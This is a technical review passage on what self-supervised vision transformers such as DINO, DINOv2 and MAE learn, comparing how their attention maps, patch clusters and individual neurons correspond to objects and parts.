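Larger transformers brought two problems that damage these pictures. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Timothée Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the patches in the largest DINOv2 network had output vectors roughly ten times larger in magnitude than the rest. These patches mostly lie in plain areas such as the sky, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already show. Classifiers could recover less about a patch's position and pixels from these vectors than from the others, but more about the image as a whole. The network apparently reused these patches to store information about the whole image.

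The high values produce bright spots in the attention maps, in places with no object. Adding a few extra tokens, called registers, removed the spots and made the maps smooth again. Registers belong to no patch, and the model discards them at the end. Darcet and colleagues found the same spots in a supervised transformer and in one trained on captions, but not in the original DINO, so a lack of labels is not the cause.

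The other problem appears when training runs for very long. Meta trained DINOv3 (2025), which has 7 billion parameters, on about 1.7 billion images. As training continued, accuracy on whole-image tasks kept rising, but the patch features became worse for outlining objects. Features from patches on the same object gradually stopped resembling one another, and features from patches elsewhere began to resemble them.

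Their remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches from an earlier stage of training. The program scales each patch's list to length 1 and stacks the lists as the rows of a table X. The product XXᵀ then holds the similarity of every pair of patches. Training adds the penalty

L = ‖XₛXₛᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where Xₛ comes from the student and X_G from an earlier version of the teacher, whose patches were still good. The norm is the sum of the squared differences between the two tables of similarities. The lists themselves can keep changing as long as the same patches remain similar. The team switched the penalty on late in training, and it repaired patches that had already deteriorated.

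### How well do the clusters match named parts?

Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, compared DINOv2 with two networks that learned from human input, CLIP and the encoder of Segment Anything (SAM). CLIP was trained on captions, and SAM learned to outline objects from a billion masks made with the help of human annotators.

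A smaller model was trained on top of each frozen network. It learns a set of part descriptors, hides 90% of an image's patches, fills the gaps with the descriptors that fit best, and tries to restore the image. The area where each descriptor fits best becomes a part. The test used PartImageNet, in which people have outlined the parts of objects from 158 categories, and the model had 50 parts to assign.

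| Frozen network | Learned from | NMI | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 55.1 | 73.3 |
| CLIP | Images and captions | 33.2 | 72.9 |
| SAM | Human-assisted outlines | 17.2 | 55.3 |

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much information a patch's discovered part gives about its annotated part. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often two points grouped together in one division are also grouped together in the other, corrected for chance. Both equal 100 for perfect agreement. DINOv2 scores well above SAM and CLIP on NMI, but CLIP almost equals it on ARI. Xia and colleagues attribute the result to SAM's focus on boundaries rather than meaning, and to CLIP's training on descriptions of whole images.

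The result supports the view that images alone can teach a network about parts, but the method still depends on labels because it compares the restored picture with the original using VGG-19, an image classifier trained with labels. Without that comparison, NMI fell from 55.1 to 19.7, a larger drop than from replacing DINOv2 with CLIP. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the three networks were trained on different images and in different ways, and none was a supervised ImageNet transformer.

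A high score doesn't guarantee that the network has found parts such as heads and legs. Removing the constraint that keeps parts distinct reduced the average number of parts per picture from 9.3 to 3.9, and the model sometimes outlined only the whole object. Yet NMI rose slightly, to 56.4. When the model had only 8 parts to assign, removing the constraint raised NMI from 33.5 to 55.7.

### Why part boundaries blur

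Even where clusters correspond to parts, their edges are imprecise. *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery* (Rawlekar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the square patches. A patch on the boundary between a bird's head and body contains pixels of both. Training could in principle have taught the network to assign such a patch clearly to one part.

Researchers tested whether DINOv2's patch features are more ambiguous near part boundaries, using 26,459 foreground patches, 21.9% of which contained pixels from more than one part. For each part, they averaged the features of patches well inside it. They then measured every patch's similarity to these averages, converted the similarities into shares, and computed the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the patch is more ambiguous. Shares of 95% head and 5% body give an entropy of 0.29 bits, and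 equal shares give 1 bit. Entropy rose towards the boundaries, with a rank correlation of −0.38 between entropy and distance from the boundary. The difference in similarity between a patch's closest and second-closest parts also shrank towards the boundaries, with a correlation of 0.36 with distance. Both correlations are moderate, so much of the ambiguity has other sources.

Part-DINO takes boundaries from the image instead. It divides the object into small regions along lines of strong contrast, averages DINOv2's features within each region, and clusters the regions. On photographs of birds divided into 16 parts, it scored 65.5 in NMI and 46.0 in ARI, compared with 56.9 and 35.1 for clustering patches. Drawing the regions along edges in DINOv2's own features gave an NMI of only 56.4, so the features help group the regions but not find their boundaries.

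Plain clustering of patches fails on human faces. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, its ARI was below 0.1 for 4, 8 and 16 parts, even with clean outlines of the faces. CelebA's annotations are points at the eyes, nose and mouth, so the clusters evidently don't separate these features. Part-DINO scored between 25 and 32 with the same frozen network, so DINOv2's patches do contain some of the information needed to separate them.

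Part-DINO needs no training of its own, but it still depends on human input. Its outlines of whole objects come from SAM 3, a later version of Segment Anything. For collections with many categories, it also builds a separate set of parts for each category from reference pictures already sorted by category, so its scores on those collections don't measure whether it can match a cat's leg to a horse's. Rawlekar and colleagues didn't test a supervised transformer, which has the same grid of patches, so their results don't show whether training without labels makes a difference.

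### Heads, clusters and single units

The mask scores support the claim that some head in DINO's last layer attends to the foreground. This is narrower than Caron and colleagues' claim that their model "automatically learns class-specific features". Researchers often describe the results as if DINO had object and part detectors like those that network dissection counts, but a dog detector should respond to dogs and ignore buses, while a foreground head highlights whichever is the subject of the photograph. Dissection would probably find a low IoU between such a head's attention map and any single concept. Caron and colleagues show heads that favour different regions of a picture, but they don't test whether one head favours the same kind of thing across pictures.

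There is fairly good evidence from several methods that clusters of patches correspond to parts of animals and vehicles, and the best methods agree substantially with human outlines. The clusters are less reliable for faces and near boundaries, and their quality depends on how many parts a person asks for and how the method finds the foreground.

These results don't show that a single unit detects a wheel or a head. Clustering depends on the distances between whole lists of numbers, which rotation preserves, as with MoCo's clusters. Attention depends on the product of a query and a key, which doesn't change if both are rotated in the same way. A principal component is a weighted mixture of all the entries. DINOv3's penalty compares only similarities, so rotation doesn't change it either. A network with one unit for each part could therefore produce the same masks, clusters and coloured pictures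 as one with every part spread over hundreds of units. Dissection would distinguish the two networks, as it did with the rotated AlexNet of Bau and colleagues.

These studies also examined the queries, keys and values, which are part of attention, and the patch lists, which carry information from layer to layer. None of the studies examined the transformer's neurons, which are in the small network that follows attention in each layer.

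## Masked autoencoders: learning by filling in missing patches

DINO and the other label-free transformers with good attention masks all learned by matching altered copies of the same photograph. Their ability to pick out objects and parts could therefore come from the matching rather than from learning without labels in general. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the masked autoencoder (MAE), a label-free method that doesn't use matching. It hides most of a photograph and learns to restore the missing pixels.

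### Hiding three quarters of a photograph

A photograph 224 pixels wide has 196 patches. At each training step, a program removes 147 of them at random. The encoder, an ordinary vision transformer, processes only the 49 that remain. A smaller transformer, the decoder, receives the 49 encoded patches and a placeholder for each missing one. The placeholders are all the same learned list of numbers, plus a code for their position. The decoder predicts the pixels of every patch, and training minimizes

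L = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where i runs over the m hidden patches, xᵢ holds a patch's true pixel values and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones. Visible patches don't count. After training, the team discards the decoder and uses the encoder on complete pictures.

Hiding so much makes the task harder, because a lone missing patch is easy to fill in from its neighbours. As the hidden share rose to 75%, the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder rose from 54.6% to 73.5%. Similar training for language models typically hides only 15% of the words.

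### What the loss rewards

With a squared error, the best prediction for a pixel is its average over all the pictures that fit the visible patches. Suppose a black dog stands in snow, and a hidden patch is either all dog (brightness 0) or all snow (brightness 1). If both are equally likely, the best prediction is 0.5 and the expected error is 0.25. If the visible patches make dog 90% likely, the best prediction is 0.1 and the expected error falls to 0.09. Information about nearby colours and textures, and about where the dog ends, therefore helps the network reduce its error.

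A masked autoencoder's loss never compares two photographs, so it doesn't directly reward the network for representing a dog in one photograph as similar to dogs in others. General information about dogs still helps the network fill in missing patches, for example when it places a second eye beside the first. But the network can use that information without giving beagles and terriers similar outputs. It also has to keep each dog's colour in order to restore it, whereas contrastive training discourages reliance on colour.

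He and colleagues' experiments fit this reasoning. Random colour shifts, a standard ingredient of contrastive training, made MAE slightly worse. So did training it to predict only the main patterns of variation in each patch, which suggests that fine detail is useful to the network. They point out that random patches rarely coincide with meaningful segments, but because the network restores whole objects plausibly, they hypothesise that it has learned many visual concepts. The restorations show that the network can continue a shape, but not how it stores the shape.

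### Regions of similar colour and texture

In *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the similarity between the features of every pair of patches in an image, then the variance of those similarities. The variance is high when some patches are very alike and others very different. It was 0.075 for MAE, 0.012 for a supervised transformer and 0.003 for MoCo. In their example images, MAE's patches formed groups by colour and texture, and the main object stood out from the background.

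The groups form early in training. The similarities between patches quickly approached their final pattern, then changed slowly. Shin and colleagues also tracked how much the decoder relied on visible patches and how much on the placeholders, which gather information about the whole picture in the decoder. After about 50 of the 400 epochs, the decoder relied more on the placeholders. The team takes this as a sign that the encoder could already group patches well.

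Another of their tests is weaker. They split each picture's patches into two groups and found higher similarity within groups than between them from the start, but the splitting algorithm is designed to find such a division. The variance is limited in a different way, because it doesn't compare the groups with outlined objects. For example, a dog with a white chest and a brown back could be split between the two groups, with its back in the same group as a brown sofa.

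*Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature* (2022) reports that masked models learn to complete shapes within a few epochs and then learn to restore texture. It measures shape bias, the share of a network's decisions that follow an object's shape when its texture suggests something else. MAE had more shape bias than a supervised network but less than MoCo v3, a contrastive method for transformers. Longer training made the masked models rely more on texture.

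### Local attention and global attention

Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, a masked method that has only a shallow prediction layer in place of MAE's decoder. Both trained the same transformer, ViT-B, on ImageNet. In the later layers, MoCo v3's patches attended to patches much farther away. They also nearly all attended to the same places, usually the outline of the main object. Park and colleagues measured this with

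NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

where q is the attending patch, k is the patch it attends to, I is their mutual information and H is entropy. If every patch attends to the same places, q reveals nothing about k and the score is 0. If every patch attends to a single different patch, the score is 1. MoCo v3 scored much lower than SimMIM in the later layers. MAE resembled SimMIM on both measures, and DINO resembled MoCo v3. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves a matching result under assumptions about the data: masked training produces diverse attention patterns, and contrastive training collapses to global ones.

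Because MoCo v3's patches take in nearly the same information, its attention layers shift all of a picture's patches together. This separates different pictures but does little to separate the patches within one. SimMIM's layers move patches individually. On photographs with altered textures, MoCo v3 relied more on shape than a supervised transformer did, and SimMIM relied more on texture than the supervised transformer did. In the 2022 shape-bias result, the supervised network relied most on texture, so the two studies rank masked and contrastive training in the same order but place supervised training differently. Training on a weighted sum of the masked and contrastive losses gave better accuracy than either loss alone, which may help explain why DINOv2's added patch loss was useful.

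A network with local attention can still find the foreground. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared six ViT-B networks and scored their attention masks against outlined objects from PartImageNet, much as Caron and colleagues had scored DINO's. The best heads of MAE, MoCo v3 and BEiT (another masked method) scored about as well as DINO's, although no part of MAE's loss applies to the class token. A network can therefore learn foreground masks without matching crops, which weakens the idea that DINO attends to the main object because two crops usually share it.

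The masks from the supervised network and CLIP were closer to the others in the early and middle layers, then got worse. From about the middle of both networks, the attention maps turned into a few scattered points that repeated across heads and had no apparent relation to the image. Labels and captions thus seem to change what the later layers attend to, rather than stop the network from separating foreground from background.

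All six networks also had heads that attend to a neighbouring patch in a fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. Walmer and colleagues argue that transformers need such heads to detect when neighbouring features are in a particular arrangement, which convolutions do by design. A unit that responds to car windows above wheels would need this information.

### Weak on categories, closer on parts

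The networks differ more in their patch features than in their masks. Walmer and colleagues averaged each network's patch features over outlined objects from COCO, clustered the averages, and measured how well the clusters matched the objects' categories. The supervised network and CLIP scored far higher than the others, followed by DINO and MoCo v3, with MAE and BEiT well below them. In the same test on outlined parts, MAE and BEiT still scored lowest, but by a much smaller margin, and DINO and MoCo v3 scored higher than CLIP.

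Three further tests needed no additional training. The scores come from each network's best layer:

| Network | Naming ImageNet pictures from similar ones | Following objects through video | Matching points between objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8% | 0.59 | 28.6% |
| CLIP | 75.8% | 0.60 | 30.7% |
| DINO | 76.1% | 0.60 | 28.3% |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6% | 0.61 | 25.9% |
| MAE | 45.2% | 0.54 | 22.7% |
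| BEiT | 26.8% | 0.58 | 24.1% |
| Random features | 0.1% | 0.06 | 1.3% |

DINO and MAE have the same design and were trained on the same photographs without labels, so the 31-point gap in the first column comes from the training method. The gap is small in the other columns. The comparison with the supervised network is harder to interpret, because that network was also trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger labelled collection.

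### Telling two dogs apart

A network that represents all dogs alike may have trouble separating two dogs in one picture. Engstler, Melas-Kyriazi and Rupprecht (2023), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Features for Learning Unsupervised Instance Segmentation*, tested this without further training. They grouped each picture's patches by the similarity of their last-layer keys, first into two clusters, then three, and so on up to six, and kept all the resulting masks. If a cluster had several unconnected areas, they made each area a separate mask. They then measured recall, the share of annotated objects that some mask matches, averaged over stricter and looser standards of overlap. They measured it separately for objects grouped by how many of the same category were in the picture.

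| Objects of the same category in the picture | COCO: DINO | COCO: MAE | PASCAL VOC: DINO | PASCAL VOC: MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 16.8% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 6.3% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 2.2% |

DINO found more of the objects that were the only one of their kind in an image, while MAE found more of those that appeared with others of the same kind. MoCo v3 had the same pattern as DINO. Recall for repeated objects was low in all cases, partly because six clusters can't cover a crowded scene.

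MAE's advantage may have little to do with objects. Engstler and colleagues observed that with more clusters, MAE's features tended to divide a picture by position, while DINO's divided objects into parts. Dividing by position separates two dogs that are side by side, even if the network has no representation of a dog. If the dogs don't touch, splitting unconnected areas separates them for DINO too, so MAE's advantage presumably comes mostly from objects that touch.

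MAE's advantage nearly disappeared when Engstler and colleagues used the masks to train a segmentation network. Average precision on COCO was 5.2 with MAE's masks and 5.0 with DINO's. The researchers suggest that DINO's cleaner outlines made up for its merged objects. They also used DINO's features to remove background masks in both cases, so the MAE result depends partly on DINO.

Later work makes MAE look worse. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from two patches' features whether they belong to the same object. Always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy on their pairs from ADE20K. The probe reached 90.2% on the large DINOv2, 84.2% on a supervised transformer, 82.9% on CLIP and only 76.3% on MAE. It worked best on MAE features from about an eighth of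 the way through the network, and on DINOv2 features from near the end.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, got a similar result on COCO. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing, was 0.54 for MAE and 0.85 for CLIP, though Singal tested only one layer and one probe per network. On DINOv2 and DINOv3, the probe wrongly joined patches from two different objects 12 to 14 percentage points more often when the objects were of the same category.

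These results are compatible with those of Engstler and colleagues. DINO's features indicate well which patches belong together but partly mix up different objects of the same kind. MAE's features mix up such objects less often but contain little information about whether two patches belong to the same object. Xia and colleagues also report that when a model restores pixels, as MAE does, the restored image can differ in structure from the original, which leaves the features of different parts poorly clustered.

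### Why fine-tuning helps so much

MAE's low scores above come from frozen features. The results change when the network can adjust a little. He and colleagues measured the accuracy of a large transformer, ViT-L, on ImageNet after training different amounts of it with labels:

| What they trained with labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only a linear classifier on the frozen MAE encoder | 73.5% |
| The classifier and the small network in the last layer | 79.1% |
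| The classifier and the whole last layer | 81.0% |
| The whole network, starting from MAE | 84.9% |
| The whole network, starting from random weights | 82.5% |

Accuracy after full fine-tuning is poor evidence of what MAE learned without labels, since a randomly initialized network reaches 82.5% when trained with labels alone (last two rows). The gain from training one layer is more informative, because the other 23 layers keep their MAE weights. MoCo v3 did better than MAE with a linear classifier but worse once the team trained even one layer. MAE therefore holds much information about categories in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

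Suppose units A and B are each on or off, and a picture shows a dog exactly when only one of them is on. If all four combinations are equally common, each unit is on in half of the dog pictures and half of the others. Dissection would find no dog detector, and a linear classifier could be right for at most three of the four combinations. A small network could check whether A and B differ and be right every time.

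A simpler cause of part of the gap is that a linear classifier usually receives one list of numbers per picture, either the class token or the average of all patches. If a wheel unit has the value 1 on two patches and 0 on the other 194, its average is about 0.01. *Attention, Please!* (2025) describes the information in masked models as spread across patches, and recommends learning which patches to weight before classifying. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) reports that MAE's patches, when selected using DINO's attention, represent a picture better than MAE's own class token. Decoder depth also affects linear accuracy, which fell from 73.5% to 65.5% when the decoder had one layer instead of eight, while accuracy after fine-tuning barely changed. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in restoring pixels, and a deep decoder does that work instead of the encoder.

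MAE's weak results may also come from its 2021 recipe rather than from pixel reconstruction itself. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (2025) makes three small changes to MAE, trains the resulting model, Pixio, on 2 billion web images, and claims results better than or comparable to DINOv3's. These results measure how useful the features are, not whether single units match objects or parts.

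If a single unit separated dogs from everything else, a linear classifier on the patches could use that unit. Poor linear results on individual patches would therefore rule out good category detectors, but good results would not show that such detectors exist, because the classifier could be combining many units. Li and colleagues found that a probe that could combine different entries of DINOv2's features recognised patches of the same object better than one that had to treat each entry separately, which suggests that this information is spread over many entries.

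## Neurons of vision transformers named and matched

In ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, each layer's neurons are in a small network that expands each patch's list of numbers from 768 to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function, and reduces it back to 768.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, used feature visualization to test which of a vision transformer's internal values people can interpret. The 768-number queries, keys and values produced mostly fine-grained patterns that looked alike in early and late layers. The 3,072 values inside the small feed-forward network produced recognisable images, with textures in early layers, then parts, then whole objects. The team suggests that 768 values have to represent too many concepts at once, while 3,072 are enough to represent them separately.

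Most of these neurons respond in a definite place, although attention lets every patch influence every other. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, one neuron responded to the gravel and not to the lizard. Neurons in the last layer respond less locally. One that prefers shopping carts responded almost evenly across the whole picture. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the network's classifier to a single patch instead of the class token, accuracy was still 75.8% on average, compared with 84.2% normally. Network dissection, which scores where a unit responds, would therefore probably miss many object neurons in the last layer of such a network.

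They also compared transformers trained with labels against CLIP. Neurons in the label-trained networks responded to single objects or common backgrounds, while some in CLIP responded to broader ideas. One CLIP neuron responded to disco balls, boomboxes and record players, and another to skulls, tombstones and bloody weapons. They didn't test DINO or MAE, so the comparison covers only training with labels and training with captions.

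### Four transformers and one list of words

The most direct comparison of neurons across kinds of training is *From Colors to Classes* by Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025). They examined 768 neurons in each of the 12 layers of four published transformers, or 9,216 neurons per network. The networks were DINOv2, MAE, CLIP and one trained with ImageNet-21k's labels.

They named the neurons with CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron the word that CLIP scores as the best match for the images that activate it most strongly. They used the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, 63,305 images from Broden, and the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP-Dissect also gives each name a similarity score, and the team kept only neurons that scored above their layer's average. The remaining neurons had 1,450 different names, which the team sorted into nine categories with the help of two chatbots,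 checking and adjusting the results by hand.

All four networks followed a similar course:

- In the first layer, colours were the largest category. In the label-trained network, 19 neurons there had the name "green".
- Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and colours had almost disappeared by the last layer.
- Objects and natural things, such as animals and plants, became dominant in the late layers.

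The number of distinct concepts rose as well, from fewer than 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. The same sequence appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, although the ResNet had more texture neurons in its middle layers. Early units in a convolutional network receive input from only a small area of the image, which might explain why simple patterns come first. Transformers have no such limit, so the sequence must have another cause in them. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several layers of calculation.

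The networks differed within this common pattern depending on their training. The label-trained network tended to have the most distinct concepts and MAE the fewest. Almost half of MAE's named neurons in the middle layers had names for textures and materials, which fits its task of restoring pixels. About a quarter of CLIP's named neurons in the late layers had names for activities, such as "golf" or "cooking", perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. DINOv2 had higher similarity scores than the others, and its number of concepts fell slightly in the early layers, then rose sharply in the last.

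DINOv2 and the label-trained network both had a very high share of neurons for natural things in the late layers. A network can therefore develop many neurons for animals and plants without being trained on labels.

### What the cutoff hides

These results don't show whether one kind of training produces more nameable neurons than another, because the cutoff makes the numbers similar by construction:

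| Network | Average cutoff | Named neurons per layer | Share of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels | 0.17 | 317 | 41% |
| DINOv2 | 0.21 | 323 | 42% |
| CLIP | 0.17 | 309 | 40% |
| MAE | 0.17 | 331 | 43% |

Suppose four neurons in one layer score 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22, and four in another score 0.18, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.30. If each layer's cutoff is its average score, 0.16 for the first and 0.24 for the second, two neurons pass in each layer. With a fixed cutoff of 0.16, two pass in the first layer and all four in the second. Using the average as the cutoff removes the difference between layers that a detector count is meant to measure.

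CLIP-Dissect suggested a cutoff of 0.16, based on a user study. At that level, the label-trained network, CLIP and MAE would gain relatively few neurons, since their average cutoffs are already close to it, while DINOv2 would probably gain many more. Dorszewski and colleagues say that DINOv2 would then stand out for having more concepts, though the categories would not change. The label-trained network's lead in distinct concepts may therefore come from the choice of cutoff.

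MAE's low number of concepts may partly reflect the shortage of English words for textures. The 1,450 words included 449 for objects and machines but only 74 for textures and materials. If almost half of MAE's 331 named neurons in a middle layer responded to textures, about 160 neurons would share at most 74 names. A network with equally varied neurons for objects would have more words available. Common words also describe patterns poorly, so two MAE neurons that respond most to different weaves might both be named "woven".

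The scores show little sign that CLIP, which learned from language, favours networks that represent the world as captions do. CLIP's own neurons scored about the same as MAE's, and DINOv2, which was trained without captions, scored highest. DINOv2's neurons may be more specialised, as the team suggests, or they may respond most strongly to kinds of picture that CLIP describes well.

The four networks also learned from different images, DINOv2 from 142 million web pictures and the label-trained network from ImageNet-21k, so the study can't separate the effect of labels from the effect of the training images. It also covers only one network of each kind.

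Two other choices limit what the study can show about object and part detectors. None of the nine categories is for parts, so a neuron for wheels would presumably count as an object neuron. The team also named the 768 outputs of each small network, rather than the 3,072 inner values it compresses to produce them. If Ghiasi and colleagues are right that compression mixes concepts together, the inner neurons might have clearer names in any of the four transformers.

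### After training on birds and blood cells

Dorszewski and colleagues continued training three of the transformers, all except MAE, on two new sets of labels, one for 200 bird species and the other for eight types of blood cell seen through a microscope. They then named the neurons again with the same images and words.

The number of distinct concepts in the late layers fell after both kinds of training. The average cutoff keeps the number of named neurons roughly constant, so the drop means more neurons shared a name. Training on blood cells increased the share of colours and textures and reduced the shares of natural things, objects and activities. Training on birds also increased the share of colours, perhaps because plumage helps tell species apart, but only slightly increased the share of natural things.

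On the bird labels, DINOv2 barely changed and reached the highest accuracy, 87%. The label-trained network also changed little and reached 84%. CLIP gained many neurons for natural things in its late layers but reached only 80%. With blood cells, which look nothing like the photographs in the original training sets, DINOv2 shifted strongly towards colours and textures.

Labels can therefore increase or reduce the variety of concepts in a network, depending on how narrow the categories are. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuning of AlexNet, in which dog units turned into detectors for things that matter in scenes. In both experiments, however, the images changed along with the labels. The concepts that seem to have vanished may also still be present, since CLIP-Dissect reports only the best name for each neuron. A neuron that once responded mainly to violins and slightly to red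 might now respond mainly to red and slightly to violins.

### Matching units without names

A comparison can avoid words altogether by asking whether units in different networks respond in the same places. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, did this for five networks that recognise images: ResNet-50s trained with ImageNet labels, with DINO and with CLIP's captions, and two transformers, one trained with DINO and one as an MAE. They also used several generative networks. The method has five steps:

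1. A generative network makes 1,600 pictures, for example of one ImageNet category, and the program records the map of every unit.
2. The five recognition networks process the same pictures. The program enlarges the smaller maps so that all have the same size.
3. The program calculates the correlation between each unit of the generator and each unit of a recognition network, over all positions in all pictures.
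4. It keeps a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. It keeps a generator unit only if that unit has a partner in all five recognition networks, and it merges generator units that closely match each other.

The correlation between units u and v is

r(u, v) = Σₓ (uₓ − ū)(vₓ − v̄) / √( Σₓ (uₓ − ū)² · Σₓ (vₓ − v̄)² )

where x runs over all positions in all pictures and ū and v̄ are the units' average values. Suppose u has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 at four positions and v has 0, 0, 10, 10. Their correlation is 1, although v's values are ten times larger. A third unit w, with 0, 1, 0, 1, has a correlation of 0 with both.

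This result depends on single units, unlike DINO's masks and clusters. If a rotation replaced u with the mixture (u + w)/√2, the correlation with v would fall from 1 to 0.71, and the mixture and v might no longer be each other's closest matches. Networks that contained the same information in different mixtures would have few matching units.

The method typically found around 50 concepts. For pictures of tench, a fish that people often hold up for the camera, these concepts included the fish and a person's head, hand and shirt. Other concepts were shading, skin tone and outlines, which Broden would miss. With a generator trained on photographs of cats, the shared units included units for noses and ears.

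This is good evidence that some part detectors form both with and without labels. The ResNet-50 classifier, the two DINO networks and the MAE all learned from ImageNet photographs, but only the ResNet-50 used the labels. The rule keeps only concepts that all four networks share, so it can't find those that only the label-trained network has, or only the others. Fifty concepts is also few for a ViT-B, whose MLP layers contain 36,864 hidden neurons, although pictures of a single category can't reveal concepts for other categories.

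Correlations can also mislead. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, the units matched as "tongue" responded where the tongue would normally be, so they may detect the area around a dog's mouth rather than the tongue itself. This matters when judging whether several networks have the same tongue detector.

### Shared units in larger networks

The 2023 rule always finds each unit's closest matches, so some pairs could arise by chance. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested this with a stricter rule, which matches two neurons only if each is the other's closest match. They matched neurons in the small networks of DINOv2, Pixio (the enlarged version of MAE) and OpenCLIP (a family of caption-trained models) with neurons in image generators. They used 50,000 generated images, spread evenly over ImageNet's categories.

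Networks with random weights had almost no matches, and larger untrained networks didn't have systematically more. Training therefore produces the shared neurons. In trained vision networks, which ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, the number of matches followed

R = c · N^α

where N is the average number of neurons in the two networks, c is a constant and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with 15 times as many neurons would then have about 4 to 7 times as many matches, and the share of neurons with a match would fall to between 26% and 44% of its earlier level. The pattern also held when a neuron needed partners in more than one family, so some neurons are common to networks trained with captions and without any text.

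The team explains this as competition for neurons. They assume that a network can represent many patterns, that the r-th most important one has weight proportional to r^(−β) with β above 1, and that the total capacity for isolating patterns grows with N. The best allocation isolates pattern r by the amount

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a rank r₀, and leaves every pattern beyond it mixed with others. With β = 2 and r₀ = 100, the 10th most important pattern has an isolation of 99, the 50th has 3 and the 100th has 0. The rank r₀ grows as N^(1/β), slower than the network itself, which gives the observed curve if β is between about 1.4 and 2.

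On this account, different networks share neurons for the most important patterns, and each network mixes the other patterns in its own way. A pattern's importance depends on how common it is and how much it helps with the task. Labels could therefore change which patterns have their own neurons, but patterns that are common and useful for many tasks would have them either way. The team didn't test this, because none of the recognition networks in the 2026 study had learned from category labels.

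Dravid and colleagues also checked whether the shared neurons are easier to interpret. They asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron had one visual theme. As OpenCLIP networks got larger, the share of neurons with a single theme rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. Most neurons are unmatched, which fits the result in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) that human raters found raw neurons harder to interpret than sparse autoencoder features in every layer. Dravid and colleagues describe DINOv3 as a failure case, so the pattern may not extend to every label-free network.

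### The layer where object concepts form

Shared units don't show whether labels make objects appear earlier or later in a network. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) compared four ViT-B networks: DINO, MAE, CLIP and one trained with labels. All but CLIP learned from the same 1,000-category version of ImageNet, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the neuron-naming study. They clustered the patches in each layer and measured how closely the groupings in two layers matched.

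The early layers of all four networks were fairly similar, and the later ones diverged. DINO and MAE were more like each other than like the other two. In CLIP, DINO and MAE, the clusters changed most between layers 6 and 7, where they began to follow ImageNet's categories more closely. In the label-trained network, the match with the categories jumped at layer 10, and the number of clusters also rose there.

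At layer 11, the other three networks arranged their clusters by meaning, with dogs close together. DINO and MAE also grouped human necks, shoulders and legs. The label-trained network's arrangement was less orderly. The team suggests that pushing similar concepts apart may help a classifier avoid confusing, say, two breeds of dog. This evidence is weaker because it comes largely from looking at maps of the clusters, and the clustering was least stable in the label-trained network's late layers.

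Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, traced how concepts in one layer affect those in later layers. They compared CLIP, the original DINO and a ViT-B trained with ImageNet's labels. For each model, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the output of the model's small networks using a few active entries from a large dictionary. The transcoder's weights give the strength of the connection from one entry to another in a later layer. The researchers multiplied each strength by how often the two entries are active together, since entries that never occur together can have a large weight between them by accident.

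To check the connections, they took 50 ImageNet categories, fixed the ten most strongly connected entries for each at their average values and measured the effect on accuracy:

| Network | Unchanged | Ten random entries fixed | Ten most connected entries fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% |
| Trained with labels | 70% | 66% | 44% |

The connections matter in all three networks, though least in DINO, so the account of DINO is probably the least complete.

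Chen and colleagues added up the connections between layers. CLIP's were densest in the deep layers, and DINO's were strongest between the early and middle layers. The label-trained network mostly connected neighbouring layers, and its concepts developed gradually. In the example they traced, a "cat" entry had already formed in this network by layer 8 of 12. They conclude that training with labels leads to abstract concepts earlier.

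The jump at layer 10 that Vielhaben and colleagues found seems to conflict with the claim about early concepts. Both could be true, since one transcoder entry for an easy category can form before the layer as a whole is organised by category. But there is much less evidence for the claim about early concepts. It rests on a single category and on totals for whole layers, and strong connections between two layers show where information passes but not whether it concerns colours or cats. The transcoder also represents attention only indirectly, and people have to decide from example pictures what each entry stands for.

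## Features extracted from vision transformers by sparse autoencoders

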